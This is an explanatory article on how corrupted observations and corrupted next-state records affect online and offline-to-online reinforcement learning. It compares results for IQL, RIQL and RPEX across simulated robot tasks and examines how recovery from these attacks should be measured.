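# Why Observation Attacks Are Harder to Recover From than Dynamics Attacks in Online Reinforcement Learning

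## What observation and dynamics attacks change in the learning loop

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In online reinforcement learning, the agent gathers its training data as it learns, so an error in the data can change its behaviour and, in turn, the data it gathers next.

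An observation attack corrupts the agent's information about its current situation, while a dynamics attack corrupts what follows an action, either in the data or in the environment itself. Researchers use the word "attack" even when the cause is an ordinary fault, such as a noisy sensor or a logging mistake.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* that observation and dynamics attacks are the hardest kinds of corruption for an agent to overcome while it learns online, especially observation attacks. They reason that a false observation disturbs both the agent's choice of actions and its estimates of their value, whereas a dynamics attack mainly disturbs the estimates.

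Judging that claim requires knowing exactly which numbers each attack alters, and the names of the attacks are a poor guide to this.

### Once round the loop

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s' | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

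A state is the true situation of the environment. For a car learning to drive, it might consist of the car's position and speed. An observation is the information the agent receives about the state. Textbooks often blur the two. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses s for either, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, warns that authors commonly write s where the symbol for an observation would be more accurate. This is harmless when the state and observation agree, but an observation attack works by making them differ.

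Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the MDP an observation function separate from its transition function and let an attacker act on either. They assume that each state has exactly one clean observation, which no other state shares. Under that assumption, the agent's trouble comes from false rather than missing information.

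In each turn of the loop, the agent receives an observation and feeds it to its policy, π(a | s), which assigns a probability to every action. The agent then draws an action from these probabilities. Sometimes it draws one that does not currently look best. This is called exploration, and without it the agent would never discover that it had underrated an action. The environment returns a reward and a next state, and the agent records the transition as (s, a, r, s').

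The record goes into a replay buffer, which stores the experience the agent learns from. The agent draws a batch of records from the buffer, updates its value estimates, updates its policy, and acts again. *Flow-Based Policy for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such a buffer as holding experience from a mixture of past policies. A false record can therefore stay in use long after the agent's behavior has changed.

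The value estimate V(s) is the total future reward the agent can expect from state s onward, and Q(s, a) is the same quantity if the agent takes action a first. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than the usual choice in that state. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of γ per step. With γ = 0.99, the setting He and colleagues use, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

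An action's value is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, so the agent learns Q by moving Q(s, a) toward the Bellman target, r + γV(s'). If the car earns a reward of 1 and reaches a state with an estimated value of 50, then with γ = 0.99 the target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. If Q(s, a) is 40, the update raises it. Because V(s') is also an estimate, any error in it passes into Q(s, a), then into the value of s, and then into the values of the states that lead to s.

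In offline-to-online learning, an agent trains on a fixed dataset that someone else collected before it enters this loop and starts learning from its own data as well. In experiments by He and colleagues, the offline phase lasts two million training steps and the online phase one million, and half of each online batch still comes from the old dataset. Their method, robust policy expansion (RPEX), keeps the old policy, trains a new one beside it, and chooses between the two policies' actions at each step.

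### The three losses of implicit Q-learning

Most of the relevant experiments use implicit Q-learning (IQL) or a variant of it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced IQL to address a specific weakness of learning from fixed data. Ordinary Q-learning builds its target from the best action in the next state, which requires comparing the Q-values of all actions, including those never tried there. With no data to correct the values of untried actions, some come out too high by accident, and taking the maximum selects them.

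IQL avoids the problem by evaluating only actions that appear in the data. It trains three functions, each by minimising a loss, a measure of error averaged over the stored records.

**The loss for V** is

L(V) = average of |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, the loss is an ordinary squared error, and V(s) settles at the mean value of the recorded actions. With a larger τ, actions that did better than V(s) get more weight than actions that did worse, so V(s) settles higher. Statisticians call this value an expectile. For example, if a state has two equally frequent actions, worth 0 and 10, the mean is 5. V(s) is 7 at τ = 0.7, which He and colleagues use for their simulated robots, and 9 at τ = 0.9. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best action in the data for that state, and the algorithm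 never has to evaluate actions outside the data.

**The loss for Q** is the squared distance from the Bellman target:

L(Q) = average of (r + γV(s') − Q(s, a))².

This loss is deliberately symmetric, because an asymmetric loss would credit an action for reaching a good state by luck. The squared error averages over all the next states that followed the same action, including false ones, since nothing in the formula distinguishes them from real ones.

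**The loss for the policy** is

L(π) = average of −exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a | s).

Minimising this loss makes each recorded action more probable, in proportion to a weight that grows with the action's advantage, so the policy imitates the better actions more. If β is 0, every action counts equally and the policy imitates whoever collected the data. If β is 3, an action with an advantage of +1 gets a weight of about 20, and one with an advantage of −1 gets about 0.05.

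The two attacks affect the loss formulas differently. The entry s appears in all three losses. V estimates the value of s, Q attaches the target to it, and the policy learns to repeat the action in it. The entry s' appears only in the loss for Q. Because V and the policy both depend on Q, a false s' can still affect them, but only through the value estimates.

*Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) later introduced robust IQL (RIQL), which, among other changes, replaces the squared error for Q with a loss that is less sensitive to extreme values. RPEX can run on top of either IQL or RIQL.

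### When an action is out of distribution

An action is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the data offer little or no support for it in the true state where the agent takes it. The definition applies to state-action pairs, so the same action can be OOD in one state but not in another. Kostrikov and colleagues express the same condition by restricting the maximum in the Bellman target to actions that the data-collecting policy could have taken in that state.

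For example, a dataset of careful driving contains thousands of hard stops, nearly all of them before junctions and sharp bends, and none on an open, straight stretch with nothing ahead. Hard braking on that stretch is OOD, although it is one of the most common manoeuvres in the data. The agent has no record of what follows it there, so its estimate of Q is a guess extrapolated from other places.

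A false observation can produce an out-of-distribution (OOD) action even when the policy is sound. If the car is on a straight but its position reading places it just before a junction, the policy will brake, as it should before a junction. Braking is ordinary given the observation but OOD given the car's true state.

False records cause a related problem. Suppose the driver braked hard at the junction, but a corrupted entry places the event on the straight. The buffer now contains an example of hard braking on the straight, and IQL treats it as an action within the data because its safeguard covers only the recorded state-action pairs, not the true states behind them.

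### Four places where corruption can enter

An attack can corrupt the learning loop either during the interaction or as records enter the buffer. Observation and dynamics attacks can each occur at either point, which gives four cases.

| Where the corruption enters | What the agent sees as it acts | What the world does | Which updates suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False input to the policy (live observation attack) | A false state | Follows its usual rules, from the true state | All three if the agent stores what it saw; none directly if the buffer keeps the true states, though the data then come from misguided actions |
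| False s in a stored record (stored observation attack) | The true state | Follows its usual rules | V, Q and the policy, all directly |
| False s' in a stored record (stored dynamics attack) | The true state | Follows its usual rules | Q directly, through the Bellman target; V and the policy through Q |
| Real change in the transition function (live dynamics attack) | The true state | Follows altered rules | None receives a false entry; new records describe the altered world, older ones the world as it was |

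*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test environments for robust learning, implements both kinds of live attack. Its "observation-disruptor" passes a perturbed state to the policy, for instance to imitate sensor noise or delay, while the environment continues from the true state. Its "environment-disruptor" changes the environment itself, for example by altering gravity or wind, or by lengthening a robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5. The effect of a live attack depends on where it happens as well as on its size. Schott and colleagues give the example of an agent on a narrow bridge, where losing nearly all its information makes the crossing practically impossible. The agent can recover from the same loss in places where many neighbouring states have similar futures.

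Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, study an attacker who intercepts and corrupts the agent's stored experience after the agent collects it but before it learns from it. In one of their examples, someone raises the recorded age of a teenage user in a recommendation system, so the system learns to make unsuitable recommendations. They distinguish this from attacks that fool a finished policy without changing it, and from attacks that alter the environment.

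The experiments that support He and colleagues' claim cover only the two stored cases. In their algorithm, the agent chooses its action from the true state, the environment responds normally, and the attack then alters the record before it enters the buffer. The agent also chooses its next action from the true state, so any harm to its behaviour must come from what it has learned.

He and colleagues also construct both attacks the same way, adding random noise to s for the observation attack and to s' for the dynamics attack. The noise shifts each coordinate by a random amount of up to ε standard deviations, where ε is the corruption scale. The main experiments set ε to 1 and use a corruption rate of 30% for the offline data and 50% for the online data. The two attacks are thus well matched in size and frequency, and differ mainly in which entry of the record is false.

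These "dynamics attacks" therefore leave the real dynamics unchanged. Gravity, friction and the robot's body stay the same, and only the record of where an action led is wrong. The name reflects how the data looks to the learner, since a dataset with altered outcomes resembles one from a different world. For this reason, Yang and colleagues, whose corruption scheme He and colleagues adopt, model a false next state as a draw from a corrupted transition function. The distinction matters little for an agent that only studies a fixed dataset. It matters much more for an agent that keeps acting, because a real change in the world would affect every step it takes, while a false record affects only what it learns.

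Terminology is no more uniform elsewhere in the field. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, covers manipulated observations and manipulated environments under separate headings, but includes noise that disrupts the agent's observations under the environment heading. Anyone comparing results across papers therefore has to check what each attack alters rather than rely on its label.

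### One faulty sensor, two false entries

The experiments corrupt s and s' separately, and Yang and colleagues state that the two can go wrong independently. This is true of records in a file but rarely of a sensor, because an agent normally uses the same reading in two consecutive records. In the standard procedure described in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (2017), the agent acts, stores (S, A, R, S'), learns from a batch, and then takes S' as its new S. One bad reading therefore creates two false entries, except at the start or end of an episode.

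Suppose that the car passes the 100, 110, 120 and 130 metre marks, and that something goes wrong at the third. The records of its position would look like this:

| What went wrong | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 → 110 | 110 → 120 | 120 → 130 |
| The sensor reads 170 instead of 120 | 100 → 110 | 110 → **170** | **170** → 130 |
| Stored observation attack on record 3 | 100 → 110 | 110 → 120 | **170** → 130 |
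| Stored dynamics attack on record 2 | 100 → 110 | 110 → **170** | 120 → 130 |
| The car really does slide to 170 | 100 → 110 | 110 → 170 | 170 → 180 |

The faulty sensor produces the false entries of both stored attacks at once. Unlike either attack, it also feeds 170 to the policy, so the agent chose the action in record 3 for a place it wasn't in. A realistic observation fault thus combines three of the four cases, including the stored dynamics attack.

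The pattern is a first clue in diagnosing a corrupted run, provided the log is still in its original order. With a faulty sensor or a real change in the world, each record starts with the value that ended the previous one. Under either stored attack, these values no longer match. A mismatch in the middle of an episode therefore suggests tampering or a problem with how the data was logged or stored, rather than a faulty sensor.

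Real faults can also produce a different pattern of errors from the experimental ones. He and colleagues draw fresh noise for each record they corrupt. A badly calibrated sensor that always reads 50 metres too far would instead record 150 → 160 and 160 → 170, so the distances travelled would be correct even though every position was wrong.

These differences limit what the comparison can establish. He and colleagues motivate their work partly with noise from real sensors, but their set-up leaves the interaction clean, which a bad sensor would not. Their observation attack reproduces one of the three effects of a sensor fault, and their dynamics attack reproduces another. We can learn from a difference in scores which false entry in a record does more damage to learning, but not whether an agent copes better with a bad sensor or with a changed world.

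## How to measure recovery, and what the experiments found

An agent has recovered when its performance returns to or exceeds its level at the start of the online phase. To detect this, researchers need at least two scores from each run, and they need to state the conditions under which they obtained each one. These conditions differ so much across studies of corrupted training that two studies can rank the attacks in opposite orders and both be correct.

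### What a fair comparison needs

Most studies score an agent by the total reward it collects in an episode, which is one attempt at the task from beginning to end. Yang and colleagues and He and colleagues convert this total into a normalised score:

100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score).

An agent that acts at random scores 0 and an expert scores 100, but an agent can score above 100 if it outperforms the expert or below 0 if it does worse than random.

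A final score alone doesn't show whether an agent has recovered. An agent that falls from 80 to 60 still scores twice as high as one that climbs from 20 to 30, but only the second has recovered. A fair comparison therefore includes both the starting and final scores, and ideally the starting score is the same for both attacks.

*ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, uses a different measure, the share of an attack's damage that a defence undoes:

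(defended score − attacked score) / (clean score − attacked score).

The result is 0 if the defence changes nothing, 1 if it restores clean performance, and negative if it makes performance worse. A defence can do well on this measure even when the agent ends below its starting score, so anyone who reports "recovery" should say whether they mean this measure or a return to the starting score.

The corruption rate and scale describe the attack but don't measure the harm it does. Both are needed because a few large errors can affect learning very differently from many small ones.

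Test conditions also affect what a score measures. Gu and colleagues distinguish tests in which a disturbance is present during both training and testing from tests in which it appears only during testing, after clean training. The two main studies of stored corruption instead train the agent on false data and test it under clean conditions, so a low score reflects what the agent has learned, not the difficulty of acting on false readings.

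Results also vary between runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Yang and colleagues average over four seeds, and He and colleagues over five. With so few runs, a gap between two scores is weak evidence of a real difference if it is no larger than the spread across seeds.

Finally, recovery means learning despite continuing false data if the attack lasts until the end of training, and repairing damage already done if it stops partway. An agent might be able to do one but not the other.

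### Offline training on corrupted data

Yang and colleagues compared seven algorithms that learn from a fixed dataset, using three simulated robots: HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Walker2d (a two-legged walker) and Hopper (which has one leg). For each robot they took a "medium-replay" dataset, which holds the records another agent accumulated while it was still learning. They corrupted one kind of entry in 30% of the records, at a scale of one standard deviation, and trained each algorithm for three million steps.

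Averaged over the three robots, plain IQL scored 33.5 under observation corruption and 18.6 under dynamics corruption, so false next states harmed it more. RIQL scored 39.4 and 57.6, gains of about 6 and 39 points. Of its changes to IQL, the modified loss for Q contributed the most, because dynamics corruption produces many extreme Bellman targets. Observation corruption thus became RIQL's main weakness largely because RIQL had reduced the harm from dynamics corruption.

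Yang and colleagues varied the corruption rate on Walker2d between 0 and 50% and found that observation attacks were the greatest challenge for RIQL. They attribute this to distribution shift, a mismatch between the states in the training data and those the agent encounters when it acts.

The results differ greatly between robots, which the averages don't show. On Walker2d, RIQL scored 28.4 under observation corruption and 78.2 under dynamics corruption. On Hopper, it scored higher under observation corruption, with 62.4 compared to 51.5 under dynamics corruption.

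Behaviour cloning, a simpler algorithm in the same study, copies the recorded actions without estimating their value. It never uses the next state, so dynamics corruption cannot affect it. It averaged 23.8 under dynamics corruption and 21.5 under observation corruption. On the better "medium-expert" datasets, half of which consist of expert demonstrations, the corresponding averages were 70.1 and 70.2. Observation corruption, which attaches some actions to the wrong states, therefore did little harm to pure imitation. This is a reason to suspect that much of the damage to IQL and RIQL comes from how observation corruption interacts with value estimates.

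Yang and colleagues also ran an adversarial version of each attack, in which the attacker searched the permitted range for the false state to which a previously trained agent assigned the lowest value, instead of drawing random noise. RIQL scored 52.2 under observation corruption and 54.0 under dynamics corruption. That difference is negligible, since the dynamics scores on Walker2d and Hopper each had a standard deviation above 20.

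RIQL did better under adversarial observation corruption than under random corruption of the same maximum size, even though the adversarial attack was designed to do more damage. On Walker2d, it scored 70.0 under adversarial corruption and 28.4 under random corruption. Yang and colleagues tuned RIQL's settings separately for each attack, which may explain part of the difference.

### Online training while the corruption continues

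The offline study measures how much corruption a learner can tolerate, but not whether it can improve afterwards. He et al. tested this by letting agents then collect their own data. They corrupted 30% of the old records and 50% of the new ones, so about 40% of an average online batch was corrupt, and the corruption continued throughout online training.

The table gives results for the three methods based on RIQL. Under "RIQL", the agent simply kept training. RIQL-PEX adds ordinary policy expansion, and RPEX changes how the agent chooses between the old and new policies. End scores are averages of the last three tests in a clean environment, with standard deviations.

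| Attack | Robot | Start | RIQL, end | RIQL-PEX, end | RPEX, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | HalfCheetah | 19.7 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 20.9 ± 5.3 | 22.5 ± 3.1 |
| Observation | Walker2d | 32.2 | 17.0 ± 2.2 | 25.6 ± 3.2 | 30.5 ± 3.6 |
| Observation | Hopper | 78.3 | 29.2 ± 6.8 | 45.9 ± 12.2 | 73.1 ± 9.7 |
| Observation | Average | 43.4 | 22.5 | 30.8 | 42.0 |
| Dynamics | HalfCheetah | 42.0 | 45.3 ± 0.8 | 44.7 ± 0.3 | 44.4 ± 0.5 |
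| Dynamics | Walker2d | 80.0 | 87.4 ± 2.7 | 89.5 ± 1.3 | 92.2 ± 1.4 |
| Dynamics | Hopper | 44.6 | 54.2 ± 13.6 | 51.0 ± 4.5 | 55.2 ± 4.7 |
| Dynamics | Average | 55.5 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 63.9 |

Under dynamics corruption, RIQL improved on all three robots, although the gain on Hopper was smaller than the spread across runs. Under observation corruption, its average score fell by almost half, so keeping the offline policy without further learning would have been better.

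Hopper accounts for more than three quarters of that fall. RIQL started there with a good policy, which scored 78.3, but after a million more steps the score was 29.2. Without Hopper, the average falls from 26.0 to 19.2 under observation corruption and rises from 61.0 to 66.4 under dynamics corruption, so the ordering is the same but the contrast is much smaller.

RPEX prevented most of the loss but didn't produce a gain. Its average under observation corruption went from 43.4 to 42.0, and every final score was within one standard deviation of its starting score. The average rose from 68.4 to 103.1 when He and colleagues corrupted the recorded actions instead, and from 66.1 to 91.6 when they corrupted the rewards, so one million steps are evidently enough for a large improvement. The rise of about 8 points under dynamics corruption is also modest compared with those gains, which supports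 He and colleagues' view that both attacks are hard.

### Where the ordering disappears or reverses

Plain IQL gave mixed results. During online training, its score fell from 17.6 to 15.4 under dynamics corruption and from 35.3 to 24.9 under observation corruption. The dynamics attack was therefore worse by final score, but the observation attack was worse by change in score.

Part of the reason is that IQL's score had little room to fall. On Hopper under dynamics corruption, it began at 0.8, about as low as a random agent. On Walker2d, where its score had some room to move in both directions, IQL improved from 8.7 to 17.0 under observation corruption and declined from 14.9 to 4.5 under dynamics corruption, the opposite of RIQL's pattern on the same robot.

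Yang and colleagues' other offline experiments include exceptions to the pattern of observation attacks harming robust learners more and dynamics attacks harming ordinary learners more. The table shows average scores over the tasks in each experiment. In each pair, the lower score indicates the more harmful attack.

| Data and corruption | IQL, observation | IQL, dynamics | RIQL, observation | RIQL, dynamics |
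|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay, random, scale 1 | 33.5 | 18.6 | 39.4 | 57.6 |
| Medium-replay, adversarial, scale 1 | 34.4 | 9.3 | 52.2 | 54.0 |
| Medium-replay, random, scale 2 (Walker2d and Hopper) | 48.6 | 6.5 | 53.1 | 61.8 |
| Medium-replay, adversarial, scale 2 (Walker2d and Hopper) | 45.7 | 1.2 | 64.3 | 48.0 |
| Medium-expert, random, scale 1 | 55.1 | 83.5 | 85.7 | 96.5 |
| AntMaze, random, scale 0.3 | 4.8 | 18.1 | 20.7 | 36.6 |

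Dynamics corruption hurt plain IQL more than observation corruption did on every medium-replay dataset, but observation corruption hurt it more on the medium-expert data and in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. Which type does more harm depends on the data as well as the algorithm. Observation corruption hurt RIQL more in every row except the adversarial attack at scale 2.

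The ordering can also disappear because of how an algorithm stores its data. Yang and colleagues tested Decision Transformer, which learns from whole sequences of states, actions and rewards instead of individual transitions. Each next state is stored only as the following state in the sequence, so the two attacks are identical. Decision Transformer averaged 51.1 under this attack on the medium-replay data. RIQL scored lower than that with false observations and higher with false next states.

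He et al. found another exception online, on two large AntMaze tasks. Because sparse rewards make these tasks harder to learn, they used milder corruption, with a rate of 20% and a scale of 0.3 offline, then 30% and 0.5 online. Averaged over ten seeds, the full RPEX method reversed the usual order, rising from 25.0 to 36.0 under observation corruption but only from 28.3 to 32.3 under dynamics corruption. RIQL-PEX kept the usual order by a small margin, falling 1.6 points under observation corruption and rising 0.6 under dynamics corruption.

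Dynamics corruption can also seriously harm a robust learner online. On Walker2d, He and colleagues doubled the scale of the online corruption to 2 and lowered its rate from 50% to 30%. RIQL-PEX's score fell from 80 to 37.6, whereas under the main setting it had risen from 80 to 89.5. The change makes the average error across all new records only a fifth larger, but it makes the average squared error 2.4 times as large, because squaring gives big errors more weight. RIQL-PEX's robustness to many moderate errors evidently did not carry over to fewer, larger ones.

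An agent can still learn despite noise of that size. In Yang and colleagues' offline experiment, which used the same rate and scale, RIQL scored 77.8 on Walker2d. Something about continuing to learn online made the agent more vulnerable, although differences in tuning may have contributed.

The same experiment shows why the definition of recovery matters. RPEX went from 80 to 77.8, so it did not quite recover if recovery means returning to the starting level. But RIQL-PEX reached 94.8 with clean new data and 37.6 with corrupt new data, so RPEX made up (77.8 − 37.6) / (94.8 − 37.6), or about 70%, of the loss from corruption. He and colleagues did not repeat the test with observation corruption, so the experiment cannot establish which attack is worse at this scale.

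### What limits the comparison

He and colleagues gave the two attacks noise of the same size and frequency, but a shift of one standard deviation in s need not be as hard to learn from as the same shift in s'. Schott and colleagues make a related point about attacks during training: because disturbances accumulate over an episode, a fixed strength can be too destructive in one setting and too mild in another, and some attacks make the task unsolvable even for an ideally adapted policy. To separate the effect of attack type from that of severity, researchers could test each attack at several strengths and compare the two at strengths that cause the same initial loss.

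The initial damage was uneven. After offline training, RIQL began the online phase on Hopper at 78.3 under observation corruption and 44.6 under dynamics corruption. On Walker2d, it began at 32.2 under observation corruption and 80.0 under dynamics corruption. A higher starting score leaves more room to fall and less room to improve, which may exaggerate the contrast between the two attacks on Hopper. This cannot explain the contrast on Walker2d, where RIQL's score fell from the lower start under observation corruption and rose from the higher start under dynamics corruption.

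He et al. applied the same type of corruption in both the offline and online phases, so every comparison between attacks also compares different starting policies and different offline datasets. A cleaner design would train one agent offline, copy it, and expose each copy to a different attack online.

The scores of those starting policies are uncertain. He et al. reran Yang et al.'s code with nominally the same corruption, but for two million steps instead of three million. On Hopper under observation corruption, RIQL's score rose from 62.4 in the original to 78.3 in the rerun, and IQL's rose from 52.0 to 75.8. On Walker2d, IQL's score fell from 27.2 to 8.7. These differences of 16 to 24 points are as large as many of the effects discussed here.

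For observation corruption only, He and colleagues also replaced RPEX's usual weighted imitation with another rule for extracting a policy from the value estimates. In an ablation that swapped one component at a time, they found that the new rule greatly improved robustness to false observations but that the usual rule worked better elsewhere. Some of RPEX's advantage under observation corruption may therefore come from the new rule rather than from how RPEX chooses between policies. The rule may also explain the reversal in AntMaze.

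This problem does not affect the results for plain RIQL, which are the most direct evidence for the ordering. He and colleagues tried three settings for the number of updates per unit of new data and reported the best result for RIQL, which still dropped from 78.3 to 29.2 on Hopper.

### Live disturbances side by side

All of these scores come from experiments that corrupted stored data. Few researchers have compared live disturbances of observations and dynamics in the same experiment, and those who have did not find a consistent ranking of the two.

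In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents for one million steps on three simulated walking and running tasks. They added noise either to the agent's observations or to its actions after it had chosen them. Action noise makes the results of the agent's choices less predictable, so to the agent it resembles a change in the dynamics. Mild observation noise badly impaired learning on the two harder tasks, while action noise noticeably reduced performance only at higher levels.

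Bordne and Biedenkapp warn against ranking the two kinds of noise by this result, because their sizes are not comparable. The robot's body and the physics of the simulation absorb part of the action noise before it reaches the next state. Bordne and Biedenkapp also expect that noise applied directly to the transitions would do damage sooner than action noise.

Noise lowers the best score that any method can reach, so a gap of ten points means more under heavy noise than under none. Bordne and Biedenkapp therefore measure each agent against the best configuration at the same noise level. This works well for comparing methods under one attack, but it would hide a difference between two attacks that lower every agent's score by different amounts.

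An earlier study, *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022), included real disturbances of the dynamics. It used the cart-pole task, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and either added noise to the agent's observations or applied a force to the top of the pole. With disturbances throughout training, even low observation noise cut the average return to nearly zero, while noise in the dynamics reduced it gradually.

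Glossop and colleagues found a different order when they trained agents without disturbances and then introduced one brief impulse during a test. A sudden push on the pole often made the agents fail, but a false reading of the same duration had no significant effect, even when it was very large. This makes physical sense because the agent sees the true state again once the sensor recovers and can correct its course, whereas a push leaves the pole actually falling.

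An agent that has already learned the task can thus easily survive brief observation faults, while lasting observation noise can prevent an agent from learning the task. Glossop and colleagues measured observation noise in metres and radians and the other disturbance in newtons, so their results cannot show which is worse at equal strength. However, the reversal between training and testing does not depend on the two being equally strong.

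Gu and colleagues' benchmark also does not show whether observation attacks are harder to recover from than dynamics attacks. They tested observation noise on HalfCheetah with standard algorithms, and changes to the environment on other robots with specialised algorithms, so any difference in the results could come from the robot or the algorithm.

### When the attack stops

He and colleagues never end an observation attack, so their results cannot show whether an agent would recover from one. Their closest test, on Walker2d, used an old dataset containing false next states and only clean new records. RPEX's score rose from 80 to 98.9, compared with 92.2 when half of the new records were corrupt. RIQL-PEX scored 94.8 with clean new records and 89.5 with half of them corrupt. Scores were thus only 5 to 7 points higher with clean new data, a difference about the size of the variation between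 runs. They report no equivalent test for false observations, which would be more informative.

Older experiments provide partial evidence. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) describes attacks on deep Q-networks (DQN), an early type of agent that learned to play Atari games from screen images. The attack began when the agent was close to its best performance, and at each step it altered the agent's inputs with a fixed probability. If the probability was low enough, the agent recovered while the attack continued. At probabilities of 0.8 and 1.0, the agent did not recover before the experiment ended.

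The researchers then tested the resulting policies without the attack. Those trained at 0.8 and 1.0 still performed far worse than before, so the attack had damaged what the agents learned and not just interfered with their observations. But the agents were no longer learning during these tests, so the results measure how much damage the attack left, not how well the agents could repair it.

The replay buffer may affect how long repair takes. *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* (2019) reports a similar experiment on cart-pole, in which agents recovered at attack probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 but not at 0.8 or 1.0. Under the stronger attacks, performance held up at first because the buffer still held clean records. That protection disappeared after about 50,000 steps, when the whole buffer had been overwritten.

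The same delay should occur when an attack stops, because the agent will keep learning from false records until new ones replace them. A score taken soon after an attack starts will therefore understate the damage, and a score taken soon after it stops may understate the eventual recovery.

In *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023) study recovery from dynamics attacks, in which an attacker alters the agents' training environment and the agents then have to work in the real one. The agents share knowledge about environments in advance, and a poisoned agent uses it to identify its actual conditions and adapt its policy. They found that this restored performance efficiently. The agents did fully recover after the attack, but they relied on a mechanism built for that purpose, and the study has no matching test for corrupted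 observations.

The timing of a repair can matter as much as its quality. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) concerns robots that follow written instructions using camera images, and an attacker who places a misleading pattern in view. The robot's policy does not learn online, but the researchers add a component trained to recover from the attack. On one set of tasks, the robot succeeded 88.1% of the time when this component took over after one short block of actions, and 39.3% when it took over after five. On a set of longer tasks, the rate fell from 47.4% to 20.5%. The pattern stayed in view throughout, so the drop reflects the delay rather than a difference in the camera images.

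To test recovery directly, researchers could subject copies of one trained agent to either an observation attack or a dynamics attack, stop both attacks after the same number of steps, and let the agents continue on clean data. They would also need two versions of the replay buffer, one with the false records and one without. If an agent recovered only with the cleaned buffer, the stored data would be the main problem. If it recovered with neither, the attack would have damaged the policy or the value estimates in a way that clean experience did not readily repair. None of these studies included that comparison. Gu and colleagues' software would support running it with attacks during training, since users can apply a disturbance at any step or episode.

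## How corrupted observations lead to wrong actions and poor exploration

In discussing their AntMaze results, He and colleagues propose a cause for why a robust learner so often gets worse under false observations but improves under false next states. In the online phase, an agent has to collect good trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and use them to improve its policy and value estimates. They argue that an observation attack disrupts collection from the start because it affects which actions the agent selects. Some of those actions are poor or even out-of-distribution (OOD), so the agent collects poor trajectories and has little to learn from. The false observations also distort the Bellman targets.

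Under a dynamics attack, they attribute the limited improvement to errors in the Bellman targets alone.

### A conflict with the experimental set-up

Taken literally, this explanation doesn't fit the experiments. The attack alters a record only after the agent has acted, so the policy never chooses an action based on a false observation. The explanation would better fit an attack that changes observations before the agent acts.

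Corruption does reach the policy's live input in one way. He et al. rescale every state, including those the agent sees as it acts, using the mean and standard deviation of the corrupted offline dataset. At their main settings, noise in 30% of the s entries raises each standard deviation by about 2.5%, which shrinks the rescaled states slightly. But they calculate these statistics from the s and s' entries together, so a dynamics attack has the same effect, and the rescaling cannot explain a difference between observation and dynamics attacks.

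How the code stores states could matter much more. After each step, the program gives the agent the new state as its next input. If a dynamics attack overwrote that state first, the policy would receive a false observation. An observation attack would not cause this problem, because it overwrites a state that the policy has already used. The pseudocode by He and colleagues avoids the problem by keeping the true and corrupted states separate. Checking that the code does the same would help anyone who reruns the experiment or diagnoses a similar run.

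### Actions filed under the wrong state

An observation attack on stored records can still change what the agent does, but only through learning. Suppose the agent takes a sensible action in state B, and the attack changes the recorded state to A. Weighted imitation trains the policy to repeat recorded actions, so the agent learns to take in A the action it chose for B. When it later does so, the result may be bad. That result enters the buffer, and the agent learns from it in the next updates. He and colleagues do not describe this process, but it reconciles their explanation with their set-up.

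Suppose an agent visits states A and B equally often, and each state has one safe action that ends the episode if taken in the other state. The agent always takes the safe action, but an attack labels 10% of each state's records as the other state. Of the records labelled A, 90% now contain A's safe action and 10% contain B's. A policy that imitates the actions in these proportions takes the wrong action 10% of the time in either state, so its chance of surviving 20 steps is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

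At first, the weights in weighted imitation do not protect the policy. The records stored under the wrong state describe successful actions, with true rewards and true next states, so their Bellman targets are high. If states A and B are about equally valuable, B's action looks as good in A as A's own action does, and the policy copies it at full weight.

A stored dynamics attack has no equivalent effect. If only s' is false, every action stays recorded under the state in which the agent took it, so no new action appears under A. The attack can change the weights of the actions already recorded under A, sometimes by a lot, so the agent may come to favour a poor action, but the data will contain a real example of that action in A.

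However, pairing actions with the wrong observations does not always ruin a policy. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, behaviour cloning, which copies all actions equally and never learns from data it collects itself, scored only about 2 points lower on average under observation corruption than under dynamics corruption.

In the theory behind RIQL, Yang and colleagues measure observation corruption in a similar way. For each state, they take the ratio of how often an action appears in the corrupted data to how often the original policy took it. In the example, B's action rises from 0% of A's records to 10%, so the ratio is infinite. Their robustness guarantee for IQL therefore does not cover cases in which misfiling adds an action to a state's records that the original policy never took there.

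### Why new experience may not correct the mistake

An agent that explores should discover its error. When it takes B's action in A and fails, the action's estimated value in A falls, and the policy chooses it less often. Continued observation corruption can block this correction by causing new successes in B to be recorded as successes in A.

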